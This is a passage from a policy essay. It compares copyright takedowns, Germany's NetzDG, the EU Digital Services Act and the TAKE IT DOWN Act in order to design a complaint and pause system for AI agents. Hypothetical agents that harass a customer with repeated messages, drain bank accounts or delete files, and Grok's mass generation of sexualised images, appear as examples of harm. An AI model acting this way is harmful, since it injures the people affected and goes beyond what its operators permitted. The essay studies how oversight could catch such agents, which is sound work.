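No one has repeated the 2013 hand check on today's much larger volume of notices. Google received 734 notices between March 2002 and August 2005, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre. In 2025 its search engine processed about five billion requests, or nearly 14 million a day, as TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports. Reading that year's requests at one minute each would take about 42,000 people working full time.

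Google refused roughly 3% of the reported addresses, and another 8% repeated earlier reports. About 35%, over 1.7 billion, were not in Google's index, so there was no search result to remove. Google puts these on a list that keeps them out of future results. Some are addresses that the senders' software has predicted a pirate site will use. A comparable rule for agents would ban accounts that an operator had not yet opened.

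The 3% includes only the errors Google noticed. TorrentFreak says Google is good at noticing them when the targeted site has some audience and reputation, so its refusals protect well-known sites better than obscure ones. In a 2017 article for the American Bar Association, Google's Caleb Donaldson described refusing a request from a doctor who had claimed copyright in a signature to hide a document about a suspended medical licence. A person would spot that at once, but most requests get no human review.

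The 2013 error rate may no longer apply, since the senders have changed. Books accounted for 4.2% of the requests that Urban and colleagues sampled. By late 2024, publishers accounted for more than half of the addresses reported that year, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Asked to Remove 10 Billion “Pirate” Search Results*. Nobody has published a check of how accurate the publishers' software is.

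### One notice, 8,100 repositories

These studies all score notices one at a time, but in 2026 a single notice produced a different kind of error. Anthropic had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, and developers were copying it on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. On 31 March, Anthropic sent GitHub a DMCA notice. According to Ars Technica, the notice identified one repository (a project's folder of code) and nearly 100 forks, which are copies that GitHub keeps linked to the original. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

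Many of the GitHub repositories taken down by Anthropic's notice were legitimate forks of its public Claude Code repository, which it had published for developers to copy. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the fork belonging to a developer known as Theo contained no leaked code, only an edit to a skill. TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos trying to yank its leaked source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the notice's breadth an accident and withdrew it for all but one repository and 96 forks, after which GitHub restored the rest.

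GitHub had designed its rules to prevent this. Disabling one repository used to automatically disable everything linked to it. In *A Better DMCA Process*, GitHub said that forks often differ from the original in important ways, that complainants would now have to investigate and list each one, and that it would separate unlisted forks from the network before acting.

GitHub's published notices show that an exception led it to disable whole networks again. In March 2025, after another Anthropic notice, GitHub (2025) disabled a network of 438 repositories. It said it did so because the network had more than 100 members and the sender had claimed that most or all of the forks infringed as much as the original. After a second notice that month, GitHub (2025) disabled a network of 15 because people were still making forks when the notice arrived. The exception has a sensible purpose, since nobody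 can list thousands of copies of a leaked file while new ones appear every minute.

GitHub cited the same allegation about the forks as its reason for disabling the 8,100 repositories. According to TechDefused, Anthropic's Boris Cherny explained that the repository in the notice belonged to a larger fork network. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that his colleague Thariq Shihipar attributed the episode to "a communication mistake". The takedown depended on a false general statement about the forks, a rule that treated the statement as sufficient for large networks, and a link between leaked and legitimate code. If any one of these had been missing, GitHub would probably have disabled about 97 repositories.

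The notice identified 97 of the items GitHub disabled, or 1.2%. If none of the other 8,000 infringed, this one notice caused as many wrongful removals as about 190,000 separate requests would have at the 2013 mismatch rate of 4.2%, even if Google had complied with every one. Yet a reviewer using the method of Urban and colleagues, who checked each item on a notice against the work, could have found all 97 items correct.

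GitHub could have tested the general statement with little effort by opening ten of the unlisted forks at random. If at least half of the forks had contained the leaked code, the chance of all ten being clean would have been less than one in a thousand. The check would therefore very probably have exposed the mistake before anyone lost access.

### The same error with a shared template

Operators often deploy agents by copying someone else's and adjusting it, as developers do with forks. Suppose a vendor sells the retention agent as a template, and 200 subscription businesses run it through the vendor's single account with a model provider. One business adds an instruction to keep writing until the customer answers. The woman who got fourteen messages complains, and her complaint is true. The provider sees one account and cuts it off, which also stops the 199 agents that did nothing wrong.

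Stopping all 200 agents would be right if the fault were in the template, for example in a default instruction to make customers feel guilty, because stopping only the reported agent would leave 199 others harassing people. The complaint can't show whether the fault is in the template, because the woman has seen only one agent's messages. If the provider had a rule like GitHub's, her sincere claim that "they all do this" would have the same effect as the statement about the forks.

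Enforcement against AI agents could have the same problem that Content ID has with bad reference files. If a platform blocked every agent whose instructions resembled those of a reported one, a single mistaken report would block the agents of every business that had bought the same template.

Checking ten of the 200 agents would again help, but the reviewer needs recent messages from each one, because the template alone won't show what a business added to it. If the messages pass through one platform, the platform can look at them. If the businesses use ordinary email, the model provider has the text of each call for as long as it keeps its logs, but it may need the vendor to identify which calls belong to which business. If all ten agents were clean, it would be unlikely, at the usual 95% confidence, that more than about a quarter of the 200 shared the fault. That would not clear the other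 190, but it would be enough to reject a claim that most of the agents have the fault.

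## What did hate-speech reporting laws produce?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) let any user complain about criminal speech on a large social network, unlike copyright takedown law. A reporting law for agents would probably also let any user complain. NetzDG made the networks publish figures on the complaints, which US copyright law does not require.

NetzDG replaced a 2015 agreement with the German justice ministry in which Facebook, Google and Twitter promised to review most reported posts within 24 hours. The youth-protection body jugendschutz.net tested the platforms in 2016 and 2017 by reporting criminal posts as an ordinary user would. YouTube deleted 90% of the posts, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%, according to the German federal government's official evaluation of the law (Bundesregierung, 2020). When jugendschutz.net reported the same posts again under its own name, the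 platforms removed nearly all of them. Since the posts were identical, the platforms must have been responding to who reported them.

### What the law required

The penalties took effect on 1 January 2018 and applied to networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. A user could complain that a post amounted to one of a list of crimes, among them incitement to hatred, insult and defamation. The network then had to:

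- remove "obviously" unlawful content within 24 hours of the complaint;
- decide on other content within seven days as a rule, or longer if the answer turned on disputed facts or if the network passed the case to a recognised self-regulation body;
- keep removed content for ten weeks as evidence;
- give both the complainant and the user who posted the content its decision and its reasons;
- publish a report every six months if it received more than 100 complaints a year.

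The Federal Office of Justice could fine a network up to €50 million. Under its guidelines, a network risked a fine for leaving content up only if its whole system failed, not for one wrong decision. The law set no fine for removing lawful posts. In the formula for an intermediary's choice, the costs of ignoring a single valid notice and of a wrongful removal were therefore both low.

### The first reports

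The table shows the number of reported items and the share each platform acted on. The German federal government compiled these figures from the platforms' reports.

| Platform | Items reported, first half of 2018 | Acted on | Items reported, second half of 2019 | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 264,818 | 11% | 843,527 | 16% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27% | 277,478 | 26% |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21% | 4,274 | 24% |

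The platforms rejected most complaints, but they were fast when they did act. In the first half of 2018, YouTube acted within 24 hours on 93% of the items it removed or blocked, and Twitter on 98%.

These shares are far below the 97.5% of copyright requests that Google reported granting in its search engine. One reason may be that YouTube was judging its own users' videos, while the search engine was judging links to other people's pages. The complaints were probably also weaker, because anyone could file one from a menu. Fining platforms for systemic failure may also have made it less risky to reject a single complaint. Nobody has separated these causes, but the figures show that an open complaints channel backed by large fines does not necessarily lead to automatic removal.

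When a post's illegality depended on facts, the platform could ask the user who posted it for their side. Twitter reported 2,502 such cases in the second half of 2019 and asked the user in 137, about 5%. Nearly every complaint about an agent's conduct also depends on facts. A reviewer who sees the fourteen messages from the retention agent does not know what the customer wrote back or what the operator told the agent to do. Twitter's figures suggest that a reviewer working to a deadline would rarely ask.

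### Why Facebook's count was so small

Facebook had more users in Germany than Twitter but reported less than 1% as many complaints. Facebook (2018) counted 886 reports naming 1,704 items.

The difference came from the design of the reporting forms. Twitter and YouTube added the NetzDG option to the menu people already used to flag posts. Facebook checked ordinary flags against its own rules and used a separate, harder-to-find form for complaints under German law. It applied NetzDG only to complaints made through that form, and reported only those. Most platforms also asked complainants to choose the criminal offence, which lawyers and campaign groups thought would put people off. YouTube grouped the offences under plainer headings. IRIS Merlin, a European newsletter on media law, reported that observers blamed Facebook's low count on its complicated procedure.

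In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for under-reporting complaints in its first report (DW, *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints*, 2019).

The office objected that the report left out complaints made through the ordinary flag. In its view, a user's report of content that is in fact unlawful counts as a NetzDG complaint whichever button the user pressed, unless the user could easily see that the button led elsewhere and that a usable alternative existed. It also found the information on reviewers' language skills and training incomplete, according to *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019).

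The office told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that it had opened about 1,440 proceedings under NetzDG and closed 583 by the end of May 2020, about two and a half years into the law. The only fine it had imposed was Facebook's, which was for an incomplete report, not for failing to remove criminal posts. That fine was still not final in September 2020.

Rules for reporting AI agents would raise the same question of what counts as a notice. The woman who received fourteen messages might press "report" on the messaging platform, reply "stop" to the agent or email the shop. If only complaints made on a special form count, the official figures could show almost none for an agent that hundreds of people have complained about.

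### Did platforms remove too much?

The German government found no sign of over-removal. It noted that platforms had removed only about 20% of reported items, and that the wrongful-removal lawsuits it knew of had all started with ordinary flags or the platforms' own initiative. It conceded that the available data could not show how good the decisions were.

That concession undercuts the argument from the 20%. Suppose two platforms each receive 1,000 complaints, 200 of them valid. One removes exactly those 200 posts, while the other removes 200 lawful posts and leaves every unlawful one up. Both report that they acted on 20%, so the figure rules out only automatic removal of every reported post. According to a parliamentary question from the liberal FDP parliamentary group (2021), the evaluation commissioned by the justice ministry called the fear of systematic over-removal mere speculation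 unless someone comprehensively reviewed the content. Without such a review, the claim that there was no over-removal is equally speculative.

Legal scholars criticized NetzDG on two grounds. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* treats it as a law that restricts speech by coercing intermediaries instead of speakers. In *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, the media lawyer Marc Liesching, with Funke and other colleagues, doubted that the law had done much. In a later question, the FDP parliamentary group (2021) quoted their finding that the evidence pointed to no direct, significant regulatory effect. Platforms removed very little content only because of NetzDG compared with what they removed, often automatically, under their own rules.

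The platforms' procedure makes both criticisms hard to test. Most platforms first checked a reported post against their own rules and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. They then compared the remaining posts with the criminal code and blocked any illegal ones, but only in Germany. A post deleted at the first step might also have been illegal, but the platform didn't have to decide whether it was. Only YouTube reported how many complaints ended at the first step. A platform worried about fines could also tighten its own rules, and every resulting deletion would look voluntary.

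Model providers already have usage policies, so the same would probably happen with agents. A provider that received a legal complaint would check the agent's conduct against its own policy first and, if it found a breach, cut the agent off without deciding whether it had broken the law.

### The study of deleted comments

One group did look at what disappeared. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that argues for wide speech rights, followed 60 large political and media pages in France, Germany and Sweden for two weeks each in June and July 2023. Its software collected comments every eight to ten minutes and noted which ones vanished, 43,497 out of 1,276,731. Legal experts from each country then judged samples of the deleted comments. These are the results in The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024):

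| | Germany | Sweden | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook comments deleted | 0.58% | 0.46% | 1.19% |
| Lawful share of those | 99.7% | 94.6% | 92.1% |
| YouTube comments deleted | 11.46% | 4.07% | 7.23% |
| Lawful share of those | 98.9% | 94.6% | 87.5% |

The data give little support to The Future of Free Speech's suggestion that the high German figures may reflect platforms' fear of NetzDG fines. Facebook deleted a smaller share of comments in Germany than in France, where NetzDG did not apply. In an earlier study with a similar method, covering five Danish media pages on Facebook, only 1.1% of deleted comments were judged illegal, which matches the result for German YouTube even though Denmark had no equivalent law.

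The researchers also could not tell whether a comment had been deleted by the platform, the page's owner, or the commenter, perhaps to fix a typo. They counted spam as lawful speech, and their data may have missed comments that automatic filters caught within minutes. Because the experts judged only deleted comments, the study did not measure how many unlawful comments stayed up, so it cannot support its suggestion that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal. It does show that criminal law explains very few of the deletions on these pages.

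### Less hate online, and slightly fewer attacks

The best evidence that NetzDG did some good comes from *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), which compared how the tweets of more and less hateful users changed after the law. The study collected 811,332 tweets containing the German word for refugee, posted between 2016 and 2019. A Google tool scored each for "toxicity", roughly the share of readers who would find it offensive.

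Among users whose earlier tweets were in the most toxic quarter, toxicity fell by 19% of the average score relative to other users. Among followers of the far-right party AfD, it fell by about 5%. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because people selected for unusually toxic tweets tend to look milder later even if nothing changes. Selecting users by the party they follow mostly avoids that problem. Both figures cover only tweets that were not deleted, so they combine the effects of deletion and of users moderating their own language. Toxicity is also different from illegality. The larger drop is roughly the difference in toxicity between demanding that "refugee scum" leave Germany and demanding that "these refugees" leave.

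The economists measured offline effects by comparing attacks on refugees across German municipalities. Places with more AfD followers on Facebook had more exposure to hateful posts, so if the law worked, attacks should have fallen most there. After the law, attacks fell by a further 1% for each standard deviation increase in followers per head. The economists also compared Germany with a mix of 21 other countries, weighted to match its earlier record, and found about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds a year. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, and a survey found no change in attitudes to refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law made attacks harder to coordinate.

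The 1% figure is small, and attacks were already falling as fewer refugees arrived. The economists found that more and less exposed places had followed similar trends before the law, which makes coincidence less likely. They also warn that a full accounting would have to include any harm to free speech, which they could not measure. In a later article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest using language models to soften hateful posts, because deleting them may distort debate.

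These results seem to contradict Liesching's finding of no significant effect. The main measure of exposure was Facebook use, but Facebook reported acting on only 362 items under NetzDG in the first half of 2018, too few to plausibly change the number of attacks across a country. If the offline effect is real, it probably came from platforms enforcing their own rules more strictly under the threat of fines, with little contribution from formal complaints. For AI agents, the penalties in a reporting law could then do more good than the reports.

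### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since displaced Germany's NetzDG. Google stopped applying NetzDG to YouTube on 25 August 2023 because the DSA takes precedence, according to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*. Article 16 of the DSA lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal. Unlike some other countries' laws, it sets no limit in hours. Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are vetted expert bodies.

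The DSA produces far more data than NetzDG did. Whenever a platform restricts content or an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains that the statement must cover what was restricted and for how long, the facts relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and how to contest the restriction. Platforms send a copy without personal data to a public database and publish periodic reports with totals.

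Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two sources for eight large platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period with standard templates. The database held 630 million statements. The shares below, calculated from their counts, are the portions of moderation that followed a notice from an ordinary person or a trusted flagger.

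| Platform | Share of actions that followed a notice, from the platform's report | Same share, from the database |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.8% | No usable figure |
| YouTube, including ads | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Instagram | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| Facebook | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| TikTok | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Snapchat | 0.02% | 72% |
| LinkedIn | 0.01% | 14% |
| Pinterest | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The platforms report that notices led to about one in 700 of their actions. But the total counts a spam account and a death threat equally, and more than 75% of the database entries from Facebook and Instagram concern accounts. Notices could matter much more for harassment or fraud than the overall share suggests.

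Snapchat listed 2,961 actions after Article 16 notices in its report and 1,755,538 in the database, so the two figures cannot describe the same activity. Trujillo and colleagues say the cause cannot be determined from the data. One possible explanation is the problem seen earlier with Facebook's form. Article 16 covers notices that something is illegal, and someone who presses "report" because a post breaks the platform's rules may or may not have sent one. If Snapchat sorted those reports differently in its two systems, that would produce a gap like this.

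X reported 388,095 actions after Article 16 notices, but Trujillo and colleagues found no matching entries in the database. The entries X did submit cover only illegal content, and nearly all are labelled as synthetic media that X handled without automation on the day it was created. The researchers call this implausible. X also sent no entries on 52 days.

The share of notices that platforms act on is harder to find under the DSA than it was under NetzDG. DSA reports give the number of notices received, items named and resulting actions, but one notice can name many items and many notices can name the same item, so dividing actions by notices doesn't give the success rate.

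Platforms must also report how well their automated moderation performs. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that broke a rule, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%. Accuracy can be this high when recall is 52% because most posts are harmless. If 100 posts in a million break a rule and the system misses 48 of them, it is right about more than 99.99% of posts. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, which suggests that it measured the two differently. Each company calculated its own figures, and none of the figures is an error rate for decisions on notices.

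### What an agent regime would have to publish

Copying these reports for agents would reproduce their main gap, since a provider could publish thousands of suspensions without anyone learning how many were right. The DSA's statement of reasons is a good start for the record of each stop, but it would need the evidence about conduct that an agent leaves behind, such as the relevant messages and tool calls. To judge the regime as a whole, outsiders would need at least:

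- the number of complaints by every route, including customer support, with the number of distinct agents and operators they concern;
- the share of stops that began with a complaint, and the share that began with the provider's own monitoring;
- the ground for each stop, either a law or the provider's own policy;
- the breadth of each stop, counted in sessions, accounts and agents, because the notice that took down 8,100 GitHub repositories would otherwise appear as one;
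- the time from complaint to stop, and from stop to any restoration;
- the error rate in an independent check of randomly chosen decisions, including complaints that the provider rejected.

The last item matters most and takes little effort. If 5% of a provider's stops were wrong, a random sample of 400 stops would normally estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. A second sample, of rejected complaints, would show how often the provider left a misbehaving agent running. NetzDG never required either sample. The contractor that monitored the platforms from 2019 filed test complaints to see how the reporting channels worked and whether complainants got an answer.

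Reviewers can check a decision only while the evidence exists. NetzDG required platforms to keep removed content for ten weeks and to publish their reports within a month of the end of each half-year. An auditor who started on the deadline would have found content from only about the last six weeks of the period. To audit complaints about AI agents from a whole reporting period, the platform would have to keep the agents' logs until after the report was published, or the auditor would have to draw the sample while complaints were still coming in.

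Trujillo and colleagues could detect the mismatch in Snapchat's data only because the DSA requires platforms to report the same information twice. With AI agents, the platform and the model provider often both hold records of the same agent. If both recorded each complaint under a shared case number, a regulator could compare their accounts and look first at the cases where they disagreed.

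## What happens when the law allows only hours?

US copyright law and the DSA set no fixed number of hours for a platform to act on a notice. NetzDG allowed 24 hours for obvious cases, and several other laws set limits between one and 48 hours. The most important feature of these laws is who has to judge the complaint before the time runs out.

| Law | What starts the clock | Limit | Who judges | Penalty |
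|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist-content regulation, in application since June 2022 | A removal order from a national authority | 1 hour | The authority | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover for systematic or persistent failure |
| France's Avia law (2020), which never took effect in this form | An official request about terrorist or child abuse material | 1 hour | The administration | A year in prison and €250,000 |
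| The same Avia law | Any user's notice about hateful or certain sexual content | 24 hours | The platform | €250,000 per failure, or €1.25 million for a company |
| India's IT rules, as amended from 20 February 2026 | A court order or government notification | 3 hours | The court or official | Loss of safe harbour |
| The same Indian rules | A complaint by or for the person shown in an intimate image or impersonated | 2 hours | The platform | Loss of safe harbour |
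| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force for platforms since 19 May 2026 | A request by or for the person shown in an intimate image | 48 hours | The platform | Up to $53,088 per violation |

India's limits had been 36 hours for orders and 24 hours for intimate images. A British amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill also sets a 48-hour limit, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

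### One hour, after an authority has decided

The EU's hour starts when the host receives an order, as the regulation's text on EU Monitor shows. An authority that has never sent that host an order must explain the procedure at least 12 hours ahead, except in an emergency. The authority has already decided that the video is terrorist propaganda, so the host doesn't have to. The host must also keep what it removes for six months, according to the standard form in the Malta Police Force's *Removal Order* (2026), so a mistaken removal can be reversed.

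Hosts can meet this deadline partly because they get so few orders. The Dutch authority issued about 330 in 2024 and 2025. Hosts obeyed almost all of them in time, and the authority fined nobody. Those orders were about a fifth of the EU total, which implies roughly 1,650 across the EU in two years, or a little over two a day. The slow part in the Netherlands was the legal assessment and the checks with police before an order went out, and the law sets no time limit on those.

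Germany's federal police issued 245 orders in 2025, down from 482 in 2024. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall to hosts removing more material after a referral, a non-binding request from the police. With a referral, the host decides whether to remove the material, and there is no order to challenge in court. Putting an authority in charge doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that moderation by authorities and platforms can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

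### Why France's Constitutional Council rejected the Avia law

France's Avia law would have given platforms one hour to act on official requests and 24 hours to act on users' notices. On 18 June 2020, the Constitutional Council struck down both limits before they took effect, ruling that they restricted free expression disproportionately.

The Council objected to the one-hour limit because the administration alone would decide what was illegal, and the content did not have to be manifestly illegal. A host could go to court, but that would not suspend the request, and no judge could rule within the hour.

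The Council said more about the 24-hour limit, which is closer to user-report enforcement. Platforms would have had to examine every reported item, however many there were, without a judge. Some of the offences were legally technical, and some posts would make sense only in context. The bill excused platforms that had examined a notice properly, but its wording was too unclear to rely on, and it made no exception for many notices arriving at once. The fine applied to each failure, whereas NetzDG penalised only systemic ones. The Council concluded that the rule could only encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was manifestly illegal.

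This was a prediction based on incentives, because the rule never took effect. The Council did not reject short deadlines as such, and in August 2022 it upheld the French law that applies the EU's one-hour rule, under which an order must give reasons and a court must decide an urgent challenge within 72 hours.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including convincing AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. A request must contain:

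- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform check;
- contact details.

The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces this part of the Act, gives platforms the same 48 hours to remove the copies. The FTC's business guide also advises platforms to number each request and tell the requester the outcome. The law firm Orrick notes in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) that it is unclear what counts as reasonable effort.

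Requesters do not have to swear that their claims are true. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that platforms need not verify the claim or even the claimant's identity, and that the Act has no penalty for knowingly false requests. The Act also has no counter-notice process, so a user whose lawful picture is removed has no statutory way to get it back, although a platform may offer its own appeal.

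The Act does not define a "valid" request, but Davis Wright Tremaine treats any request with the four items as valid. On that reading, a platform might break the 48-hour rule by leaving a picture up after a complete request, even if it investigated and correctly found that the picture was consensual. The FTC or a court could read "valid" more narrowly, but a cautious platform would not want to rely on that.

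A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable for doing so, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The law firm Perkins Coie argues that this favours platforms that remove everything, while those that review closely take on risk. To defend a decision to leave a post up, a platform would have to show the post to the FTC, and the Stored Communications Act generally bars many services from handing users' content to the government without a warrant or consent. But the immunity is narrower than the firm suggests. It covers removal "based on facts or circumstances" that make the unlawful publication apparent, and a platform that removes images without looking at them would struggle to meet that condition. This limit probably matters little in practice, because users can rarely win a lawsuit over a deleted post even without the immunity.

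The Act is poorly suited to misbehaving agents. It targets images, so a platform could remove an agent's posts and leave its account open. It also exempts email. If an agent generated a new fake of the same woman every minute, none would be identical copies, so she would have to report each one.

### The first months of enforcement

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, X, Reddit and Discord, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore requests or have no process for them.

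The next day, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that run "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It accused them of having no process for requesting removal, so the letters do not show how the agency would treat a platform that judged a request wrongly. In its letter template, the FTC (2026) states that the letter is not a formal finding and asks the company to make contact within 48 hours.

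Prosecutors enforced the law's criminal provisions sooner. Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests under the Act. In June the Justice Department also seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In late September the FTC was still inviting reports about platforms in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not appear to have sued or fined any platform by then.

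There are no good figures on abuse yet. The Act does not require platforms to publish any, and Discord (2026), whose latest report covers the period up to March 2026, says only that it will publish data later. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, asked in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* for the number of requests, the share that platforms rejected and the number of images they later restored. Pfefferkorn expects the law to produce a "remove first, ask questions never" approach, but also thinks it could do a lot of good for victims who fear that the images will turn up whenever someone searches for their name. Without such numbers, the argument that the Act causes over-removal is based on its incentives and on the record of copyright takedown.

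### The $53,088 penalty in the formula

With the maximum penalty as the cost of ignoring a valid request, and $100 again as the cost of a wrongful removal, removing is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{100}{100 + 53{,}088} \approx 0.2\%.$$

The platform would remove an image even if there were only a one in 530 chance that the request was right. In CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, similarly says that a lawyer who has to answer "is it worth $53,000 for me to keep this post up" will always decide to take it down.

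Checking requests first saves the platform money only if the reviewer almost never rejects a valid one. Suppose half of all requests are false, and a reviewer costing $40 an hour spends 12 minutes on each, or $8 per request. Removing everything costs $50 per request on average, so a perfect reviewer would save $42. But each valid request wrongly rejected could cost $53,088, so rejecting more than about one valid request in 630 would cost more than the review saves. Few people could be that accurate when judging consent from a picture and a short statement.

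These figures overstate the pressure because $53,088 is a maximum, and the FTC has to notice the failure and choose to act. If the chance of that were 1%, the expected cost would be about $531 and the threshold about 16%. Branum doubts that the agency has the staff to police content moderation at this scale. But several copies of one image might count as several violations, which would lower the threshold.

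As with copyright, the platform's threshold ignores other people's losses. Suppose a real victim loses the equivalent of $50,000 while an image stays up, and a user whose lawful picture is removed loses $500. Counting only those two people, removal is justified when the probability that the report is valid exceeds about 1%. A very low threshold may therefore be roughly right for intimate images, even though the platform sets it for its own reasons. The same threshold would be far too low for an agent that runs a shop's customer service, because wrongly stopping it would cost far more than $500.

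### When the queue passes the deadline

A deadline does not create the hours of work needed to meet it. Let $N$ be the number of notices a day, $m$ the minutes each review takes and $R$ the number of reviewers, each with six productive hours (360 minutes) a day. They can decide

$$C = \frac{360R}{m}$$

notices a day. If $N$ is larger than $C$, the backlog grows by $N - C$ every day. When reviewers take notices in order, the waiting time reaches a deadline of $D$ days after

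$$t = \frac{D \times C}{N - C}$$

days. With 1,000 notices a day, 12 minutes a review and 30 reviewers working in shifts round the clock, $C$ is 900. The wait passes 48 hours on day 18, 24 hours on day 9, and one hour after only nine hours. From then on, 100 notices a day reach the deadline unread, and a default rule decides them. If the default is removal, the platform removes 10% of reported items without looking, whatever the legal limit. A longer limit only postpones this, and the cure is more reviewers or faster reviews.

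The length of the time limit matters much more when many notices arrive at once. Suppose a platform has 40 reviewers who together can handle 1,200 notices a day and normally have time to spare. If a scandal brings in 3,000 extra notices, the reviewers would need two and a half days to clear them, even if they worked on nothing else.

| Time limit | Extra notices reviewed in time | Extra notices decided by default |
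|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2,400 | 600 |
| 24 hours | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 2 hours | 100 | 2,900 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 2,950 |

Here most of the reviews can still be done within a 48-hour limit, but almost none within one hour. The EU can use a one-hour limit because its hosts get a handful of orders and don't have to make a judgment. Platforms under India's two-hour limit for intimate images have neither advantage, though they only have to decide whether the content is, on its face, the kind of image the complaint describes.

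Complaints about agents would take longer to review, perhaps an hour each if the reviewer had to read the whole exchange and the agent's tool calls. The same 40 reviewers could then decide 240 of 1,000 cases a day, and the other 760 would go to the default.

Some of the delay would come from waiting for the operator and the model provider, which hold part of the evidence. If the operator takes a day to answer the platform's questions, the platform will miss a 24-hour limit no matter how many reviewers it employs.

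### What speed is worth

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes the best evidence that legal pressure works, an experiment that Qiwei Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran on X. They uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of people who do not exist and reported them while posing as those people. Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 images reported as copyright infringement, but in three weeks it removed none of the 25 reported under its own policy on non-consensual nudity.

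The experiment shows the effect of liability without a fixed deadline. It can't show how many lawful images a fast system would remove, because every image in it was a legitimate target for removal. But it weakens the case that platforms will act quickly on their own. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) likewise found that most platforms keep a reported intimate image visible instead of presuming it should come down.

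Delay can also do more harm when the source is a tool that keeps producing images. Earlier in 2026, people used Grok, Elon Musk's AI model, to undress women and minors in photographs, and researchers estimated that it made three million sexualised images within days, according to CTV News. No process that handles one image at a time could have kept up, but switching off the image feature would have stopped all of it at once.

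The retention agent is a milder case. It sent the woman fourteen messages in two days, so under a 48-hour limit she could receive another fourteen before anyone had to act. An agent draining bank accounts or deleting files would do far more damage in that time, and a refund or a backup may not undo it.

### A pause or a permanent stop

The need to act quickly is a reason to pause an agent while someone finds out what it did, but a much weaker reason to remove it permanently. Suppose a harmful agent causes $200 of damage an hour and a review takes 48 hours. Pausing or removing it immediately would prevent the same $9,600 of damage, because the review would stop a harmful agent after 48 hours anyway. If the agent is innocent, pausing it costs its operator $20 an hour, or $960, while removing it permanently costs $20,000 in lost business. Pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the complaint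 is right exceeds 960 / 10,560, or about 9%. For permanent removal, the chance must exceed 20,000 / 29,600, or about 68%.

A quick pause is therefore easiest to justify when the damage is continuing or hard to reverse, the agent can resume where it left off, and the pause covers only the conduct in the complaint. Blocking the retention agent from writing to one woman barely affects its operator, but pausing its whole account needs better evidence because it affects every other customer too. If an agent bought the wrong goods yesterday and has finished its task, a pause would prevent nothing. For some work, such as selling tickets on the one day they go on sale, a short pause is as bad as a permanent one.

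Platforms already use temporary measures on a large scale. Between March 2025 and March 2026, excluding spam accounts, Discord counted 3.2 million permanent bans and 6.3 million lesser actions, such as warnings and feature restrictions. It does not report how many of either were mistakes.

The provider also has to decide when a pause ends. If 760 agents are paused each day and reviewers never reach them, a pause that lasts until review is effectively permanent. If pauses expire automatically after 48 hours, harmful agents resume unchecked along with the innocent ones. A provider can choose between these defaults according to the alleged harm, keeping an agent paused when the complaint concerns emptied bank accounts and letting it resume when the complaint concerns rude messages, but it then has to rely on the complainant's description of the harm.

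## Who files false reports, and would AI agents do so?

When a provider has only the complainant's account of what an agent did, some complainants will lie. A *weaponized report* is a notice filed to harm the target, whether or not the target broke a rule. People have used such reports to silence critics, remove competitors, extort money and gang up on individuals, and some now sell them as a service. The known cases come from copyright and social media, but all of these motives could apply to an agent.

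### Silencing critics

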